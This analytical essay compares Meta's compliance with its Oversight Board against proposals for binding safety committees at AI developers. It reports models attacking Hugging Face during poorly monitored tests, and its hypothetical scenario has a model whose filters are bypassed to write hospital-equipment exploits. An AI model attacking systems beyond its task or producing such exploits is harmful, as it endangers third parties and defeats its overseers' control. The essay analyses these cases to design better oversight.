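Meta says it has implemented every ruling, and the Oversight Board agrees in its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025). The board had published more than 200 decisions by then. An override rate of zero is believable because a breach would be hard to hide. The user would notice if a post that the board had ordered Meta to restore was still missing a week later.

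But many of those decisions did not require Meta to do anything. Of the 65 in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed it. In others, the board agrees with Meta. Meta has therefore had to do something it didn't want to do well under 200 times.

The board has also declined to use its binding power on a question that mattered a great deal to Meta. In 2021 Meta asked whether to permanently ban Donald Trump over the Capitol riot, and the board returned the decision to the company.

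### Two tallies of the same advice

The board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025. Its staff check what Meta has done about each one and ask for proof.

| The board's assessment, August 2025 | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in full | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in part | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
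| Meta says it has done it or already did it, but published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 |

(The rows add up to 315. The other two may have been waiting for a first response.)

Meta had made some kind of decision on 226 recommendations, excluding the 89 still in progress. It openly declined 20% of the 226. The override rate is 32% if it includes recommendations that Meta left out or reframed, and 53% if it also includes those partially implemented. The 53% figure is the most comparable to the 14% for Norway's central bank, which also includes partial overrides. However, the two bodies ask for very different things, and Meta may still finish some of the partially implemented recommendations.

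The board's own, more flattering headline figure is that 74% of its recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does", although the rows in its table give 77%. The five-year report shortens this to a claim that Meta "has implemented 75%". Published information confirms full or partial implementation for only 107 of the 317 recommendations, or about a third.

Meta's similar-looking figure measures something different, because it counts a promise to consider a recommendation the same as carrying it out. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, published in August 2025, said that the company had committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of, 81% of 309 recommendations. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure as 80% of the 326 recommendations the company had answered by the end of 2025.

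Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table that the company last updated on 5 June 2026, lists Meta's response to each recommendation. From January to that date, Meta responded to 21. It promised to implement four in full and nine in part, said it already did four, was still assessing three, and refused one. The refusal rate is under 5%, but if partial implementation counts as an override, Meta overrode 10 of the 18 recommendations it had decided on.

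### What "complete" means

Meta and the Oversight Board sometimes disagree about whether Meta has implemented a recommendation. In an early case about breast cancer photos, the board asked for a way to reverse mistaken removals of permitted nudity. A table by the board shows that Meta labelled this recommendation "implemented fully", while the board recorded it as declined after a feasibility assessment.

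Most of the differences are subtler. The board often states what would satisfy it, and Meta marks the work as complete without meeting that test. For example, the board asked for a separate section on governments' requests to remove health misinformation. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked this as complete and pointed to its existing reports, which don't single out such requests. The board had also asked for figures on account restrictions in every region and country, but Meta published them only for the European Union and closed the matter.

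Meta defines "complete" to include partial implementation, so the label means that Meta has finished with a recommendation, even if it did not do everything the board asked. Anyone can find what was left undone by comparing the board's test for each recommendation with Meta's answer, but doing this for hundreds of recommendations takes patience.

Similar recommendations complicate the count further. The board asked for data on government removal requests in three separate cases, and Meta tracks all three as one piece of work. A single decision by Meta to change its practice or refuse can therefore add three successes or three failures to the board's tally.

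Nobody outside Meta and the board appears to have published a count of implemented recommendations. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the board with real independence from Meta and meaningful reforms, and Ang and Haristya (2024), in *The Governance, Legitimacy and Efficacy of Facebook’s Oversight Board*, analyse its structure. Neither paper is an audit of implementation. Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board’s Impact* says that assessments of the board's effects rely mainly on Meta's internal data, though the board runs some checks itself. Both organisations gain from a high figure, because it makes the board look influential and Meta look responsible. To check the figure, an outsider could draw 50 recommendations at random and judge each against the board's published test.

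### Advice that Meta took three years to follow

When Meta removed a post, it often didn't tell the user which rule the post had broken, so the user couldn't avoid repeating the mistake or write a convincing appeal. The board raised this in the breast cancer case in early 2021 and in at least six others. Since 2024, Meta has told users which policy it believes they broke.

A count of overrides in 2022 or 2023 would have missed this success, much as a one-year count misses drugs that the FDA approves later. The success also suggests that a standing body can gain from repeating a recommendation. Each new case gave the board another example of the harm and required another public answer from Meta. We can't tell how much the repetition mattered, because Meta may just have needed the time to build the system.

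Meta moved faster on cross-check, a system that gives posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removes them. A whistleblower had revealed the system, which could leave posts that broke the rules up for days or even weeks while they awaited review. In December 2022 the board made 32 recommendations. Meta admitted "a lack of governance" and changed how it chooses and audits the accounts on the list. It also reported that 90% of the reviews in the first half of 2023 took 96% less time to resolve than in the previous half-year. That figure is Meta's own, and some of the work may have begun before the board gave its advice.

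### A refusal on privacy grounds

Researchers and journalists used Meta's CrowdTangle tool to follow what spread on the company's platforms, until Meta replaced it with the Meta Content Library. The board recommended that former CrowdTangle users get access to the library within three weeks of applying. The board would be satisfied when Meta gave it a complete list of those users and their waiting times, showing that at least 75% had waited three weeks or less.

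Meta launched a new application portal and published a guide with approximate review times. It refused to share the list, citing its privacy programme, and then marked the recommendation as partly implemented and complete.

Privacy is a reasonable ground for withholding names, but it doesn't explain why Meta gave no figure for the share of applicants who got access within three weeks, since that figure would identify nobody. The duty to respond was useful here because it made Meta give a reason that outsiders can examine, but it didn't make Meta explain why it left out the figure.

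### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and women "household objects or property", and that it would stop scanning proactively for less severe violations. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Platformer reports that the announcement took the board by surprise.

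Meta bypassed the board here without breaking any rule, because the bylaws let it ask for an opinion on a policy but never require it to. Meta can therefore change the rule for billions of posts without consulting the board, even though it must obey the board's decision on a single post.

The board's first statement welcomed the review of fact-checking. The board became more critical in April, when it ruled on two videos about transgender women that users had reported before the changes. A majority agreed with Meta that both could stay up. But the board called the new policies "hastily announced", according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*, and made 17 recommendations about the overhaul. It asked Meta to assess how the changes could harm LGBT people, to report on this every six months, and to delete the word "transgenderism"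 from the policy.

Meta responded on 20 June 2025, within the 60-day deadline. Almost a year later, its table still listed all three requests as "Assessing Feasibility". Deleting one word is not technically hard, so the delay probably reflects reluctance. Meta has to respond by the deadline but doesn't have to decide by then, so it can comply by saying it will consider the recommendations. Meta's 80% figure includes advice it is still exploring, so these recommendations raise it.

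Meta did consult the board about expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. The board accepted the request for an opinion in November 2025. Meta asked which factors should guide the expansion, though the board had never had the chance to discuss whether to adopt the system. The opinion was public by 27 March 2026, the date of finanzen.at's news item *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board Over Expanding Community* (2026). The board wanted Meta to hold back the expansion where notes could endanger people, until it could show that it had reduced the risk. Meta's table dates its response, "Implementing in Part", to 5 June, about ten days after the deadline.

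The board has sometimes stayed silent when no rule prevented it from speaking. Platformer points out that it didn't respond to reports in 2025 that Meta's policies let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, agreed that it could speak more generally, and said that thinking of it as a court had held it back.

### Why the gap doesn't measure binding force

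Meta has overridden none of the board's binding rulings, but it has overridden between a fifth and a half of the recommendations it has decided on. Binding force may not fully explain this difference, because recommendations can also be harder to carry out. Restoring a post takes a moment and affects few people, while a recommendation may require new software, more moderators in dozens of languages, or a dispute with a government.

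In the override model, the gap in compliance between rulings and recommendations could be wider than the real one even if neither were binding. Suppose Meta always loses trust worth 2 when it defies the board. If ignoring a ruling on a post is worth between 0 and 1 to Meta, it obeys every ruling. If ignoring a recommendation is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, it ignores 80% of recommendations.

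Meta also chose which decisions would bind it. It probably accepted binding rulings on individual posts because they burdened it so little, and it probably would have refused a board that could rewrite its policies. Carozza told Platformer that it has "always been a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much by themselves.

Comparing how Meta treats the original post and identical copies would be a fairer test of binding force. Restoring a copy takes about as much effort as restoring the original, but Meta has to act on copies only if it judges that it can. Binding force would seem to add little for decisions this easy to carry out if Meta dealt with nearly all the copies, but it would probably be making a difference if Meta left many of them alone. For this comparison, Meta would have to publish how many copies it found after each ruling and what it did with them.

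## Should safety advice at AI developers bind?

Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, which cost the company little to follow. Withholding an AI model can cost a developer far more. Schuett and colleagues think a board with binding powers would probably reduce risk more than an advisory one and would be a more credible commitment to safety. They also expect many companies to refuse to grant such powers because doing so would reduce their own.

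### The case for a veto

Companies are most tempted to override a safety warning when a competitor is about to release something better. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, made this point in WBOI's interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). All the leading companies say they want to develop AI the right way, but she questioned whether the public can trust a company with a rival close behind to weigh the risks as the public would.

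Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $500 million, and releasing its model now carries a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage that the delay would prevent. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the delay is worth it for society. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and a chief executive who considers only the company's finances will release the model. Better advice wouldn't change that decision, because the chief executive can agree with the committee about the 1% and still go ahead.

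*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next, describes a warning that two employees emailed to executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees wrote that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no protections. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously. A committee with a veto could have stopped the tests only if it had known about the emails, so the case supports a reporting duty at least as strongly as it supports binding power.

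The other main argument for a veto is that some harm may be permanent, whereas a company can end an unnecessary delay. When Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned in 2026, argues that AI companies have far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation, even though losing control of AI would do more harm than any single meltdown (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

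A committee veto adds redundancy by requiring two approvals. Suppose the chief executive misses one dangerous model in ten and the committee misses one in five. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous model in 50 gets past both. But if each wrongly objects to a tenth of the safe models, the company holds back 19% of safe models instead of 10%. In practice the two read the same test results and make many of the same mistakes, so a veto would stop fewer additional dangerous models and hold back fewer additional safe ones.

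### Five objections

A committee may know too little or move too slowly. Schuett and colleagues point out that outside members usually work part-time, and that a company can withhold information from them or bury it in long documents. Toner adds that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, so the committee may be as unsure as the chief executive. It would help to give the committee staff, direct access to test results and a deadline, such as letting the release go ahead if it hasn't answered within ten days. Those measures don't help when nobody knows whether a model is safe. The risk of irreversible harm is then a reason to wait, but it would apply every time, so the committee also needs a standard for when the evidence is good enough.

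It's also unclear to whom a powerful committee would answer. Schuett and colleagues accept that such a committee needs oversight and suggest a central body to oversee the committees of several companies, but someone would then have to oversee that body. A better reply is that the chief executive isn't accountable to most of the people at risk either. Directors and investors can remove a chief executive, but patients can't, even if hackers use the company's AI to shut down their hospital. If the committee has to give reasons and a large majority of directors can reverse its decisions, it answers to somebody, though its decisions then bind the company less.

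A veto could make the committee timid. A member who sees a 20% chance of a serious fault can easily mention it when the committee only advises. If mentioning it would stop a product and cost the company $500 million, the member may keep quiet because it's probably a false alarm. A veto may also change who gets appointed, because a company will look for agreeable people to fill a post that can stop its products. An adviser who notices problems but has to persuade the chief executive may be more useful than a member with a veto who never notices them. The committee could reduce the first problem by recording doubts freely and voting to block only for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Avoiding the second would require someone other than the chief executive to choose the members.

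Even a strong committee is vulnerable if the company can replace it or rewrite its powers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that an independent board make the final decision on whether employees may use a new model, after a report from a staff team. The board could consist of outside experts, but the company would then appoint them. A company can also drop its own promises. thezvi reproduces a complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. The remedy is to base the committee's power on rules that management can't change alone. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect some of the directors. Powers set by law would be even harder to undo.

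A company that binds itself may also fall behind less careful competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic can influence other companies' safety practices more when it leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. If a committee held back Anthropic but not its rivals, the public might end up using less safe models. This is a good argument for applying the same rule to every developer, and Amodei proposes legislation on risk assessment, outside audits and the pace of development. It is a weaker argument against a veto limited to the worst dangers, because a company would rarely have to obey it.

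### Reasons, notice and time to reverse

Several designs let a committee delay or expose an override of its advice without giving it the final decision. The mildest requires the chief executive to write down the reasons before the decision takes effect. This mainly prevents careless overrides. Writing the memo takes perhaps a day, and it could later appear in a lawsuit, so lawyers may make it vaguer. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. A company with such checkpoints could require the committee's advice to be on file before a model passes each one, along with a signed response if the chief executive disagrees. This would also make the committee harder to bypass.

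Automatic notice to independent directors would tell them about overrides that the board would otherwise never hear about. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that partly addresses this problem. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should have an independent board committee that receives reports from an internal oversight team and an outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. But the reports cover whether safeguards work, so a company could give its directors all of them without mentioning that the chief executive had rejected a recommendation to delay. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is also voluntary.

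At OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit board's safety committee, can attend every meeting of the separate board that runs the business and see the information it gets about safety decisions (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). This access helps only if management tells the business board when it disagrees with the committee. It would work better to send directors a short form for every model release, not just when the chief executive overrides the committee. The form would give the date of the committee's advice, what it recommended and what the chief executive decided. A missing date would show that the committee had been bypassed. The main drawbacks are that the forms would take up directors' time and that the chief executive would be more tempted to ask for softer advice.

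Telling directors that the chief executive has overridden safety advice is of little use if the model is released the same day. A waiting period gives them time to reverse the decision. British planning rules include a similar wait of 21 days. A waiting period costs less than a veto because it applies only when the chief executive wants to override the committee. If that happens twice a year and the wait is 14 days, the company loses 28 days of sales in total across all its products. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, but directors should have to approve each use because the company might otherwise label every launch urgent.

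Schuett and colleagues mention a power to delay releases as an alternative to a veto. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* similarly proposes that decisions to block or release a model under government vetting have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Of the designs here, the waiting period preserves the most of a veto's benefit, because it prevents irreversible harm while somebody else looks at the evidence. But it depends on directors being willing to disagree with the chief executive, and Blue Bell's directors were not.

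### Telling a regulator and, later, the public

A confidential report to a regulator is a safeguard against directors who share the chief executive's incentives. The EU has a precedent for fast reporting of this kind: since September, makers of digital products have had 24 hours to report a security flaw once they learn that attackers are using it (The Next Web, 2026). An AI developer could have the same 24 hours to report that it plans to release a model against safety advice.

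The regulator would have limited power to act on the report. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI companies don't have to justify their safety decisions to any outside forum, and that California's law covers reporting but not the authority to release a model. Companies don't need approval from the US or the EU before releasing a model. The European Commission can start an evaluation if a company's documentation is insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert, and a report of a rejected warning might lead to either condition being met.

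*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what developers should reveal about models that only their employees use, including how they govern them. Its framework covers both public documents and private reports to regulators, so it could include overrides that are too sensitive to publish. Current practice is vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies, because OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what it would share. A private report creates another copy that someone could steal, so the regulator should normally get a summary.

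Publishing the advice months later lets outsiders learn from an override without giving attackers fresh information, but it comes too late to stop the release. The terms OpenAI agreed with outside assessors in November 2026 could serve as a model. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

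Under those terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if a safety adviser told Apollo that the chief executive had overruled the committee, the report might have to leave this out. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

### Counting overrides and protecting advisers

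If every developer published the yearly count suggested earlier for OpenAI, overrides would no longer go unreported, and publishing it would take very little effort. Meta's Oversight Board already publishes its assessment of the company's responses, according to Just Security. The count should also include releases on which nobody asked for advice, since a company could otherwise improve its figures by bypassing the committee.

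Someone has to check the count, and evaluators could do this by comparing the list of releases with the committee's files. Amodei wants evaluators with employee-like access to check whether companies follow the practices they claim, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If a company releases only two models in a year, the count alone may reveal which one the committee opposed. A regulator could avoid this by publishing a combined figure for all developers, but readers then couldn't tell which company ignored its advisers.

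Of these designs, only protection from dismissal is aimed mainly at keeping members from softening their advice. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the code of conduct. Removal from Meta's board also requires a serious reason. The drawback is that a company may have to keep a poor adviser until the term ends. An employee on a committee could also lose salary or a promotion, so the rule would have to cover those too. Funding puts similar pressure on a whole committee, and Just Security suggests that an industry-supported public fund could help pay for bodies like Meta's board.

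### One disputed release, day by day

Suppose an AI developer combines these designs, with a 14-day waiting period. On day 0 its safety committee reports that requests phrased a certain way get past a new model's filters. The model then writes working attacks on a common brand of hospital network equipment, using a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. The committee votes 5–2 to advise a 60-day delay. On day 1 the chief executive decides to release the model on day 15, believing that a better filter, due on day 10, will be enough.

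Only the phrasing and the flaw would help an attacker much, so the vote, the recommended delay and the chief executive's reasons can go to more people.

| Day | Who is told | What they learn | What the company leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Chief executive | The advice, the vote and all the test results | Nothing |
| 0 | Equipment manufacturer | The flaw in its product | The disagreement and the phrasing |
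| 1 | Independent directors | The advice, the vote and the chief executive's reasons, with the full results on a secure computer | Nothing, but they can't take copies of the results |
| 2 | Regulator | The planned override, the general danger and the release date | The phrasing and the flaw, unless staff with security clearance need them |
| 15 | Public | That advisers wanted a longer delay because of hacking risks, and that the directors reviewed the decision | The equipment, the flaw and the phrasing |
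| 105 | Public | The vote, both sides' reasons and a summary of the tests | The phrasing, and the flaw if hospitals haven't fixed it |

The new filter is ready on day 10, and an outside evaluator spends two days trying to get past it without success. On day 13 the directors hear from the committee's chair and the chief executive. If the evaluator had succeeded, the directors could have ordered the full delay. Two days is a short test, but the manufacturer expects to have a fix on day 20, and the directors let the release go ahead.

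The notice on day 15 carries some risk, because attackers could learn from it that the model may be worth trying. OpenAI disclosed Astra's hacking abilities in stages, describing the danger without giving anyone a method. On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" a critical level (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)), and 25 days later it confirmed that level. But Astra wasn't yet on sale, whereas attackers could use the model in this example at once. If the directors thought the notice too dangerous, they could postpone it until day 45, provided they fixed that date in advance and told the regulator.

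The company's year-end count includes one override. If the directors had ordered the delay, the count would instead include one more piece of advice followed.

The schedule still depends on the committee asking for the delay it wants. If the members had expected opposition and asked for only 15 days, the chief executive would have accepted, and neither the directors nor the regulator would have heard of a dispute. Each member could therefore write down a preferred delay before the committee meets, and the directors could receive those notes with the release form. If the members wanted 60 days but the committee asked for 15, it would then have to explain the difference.
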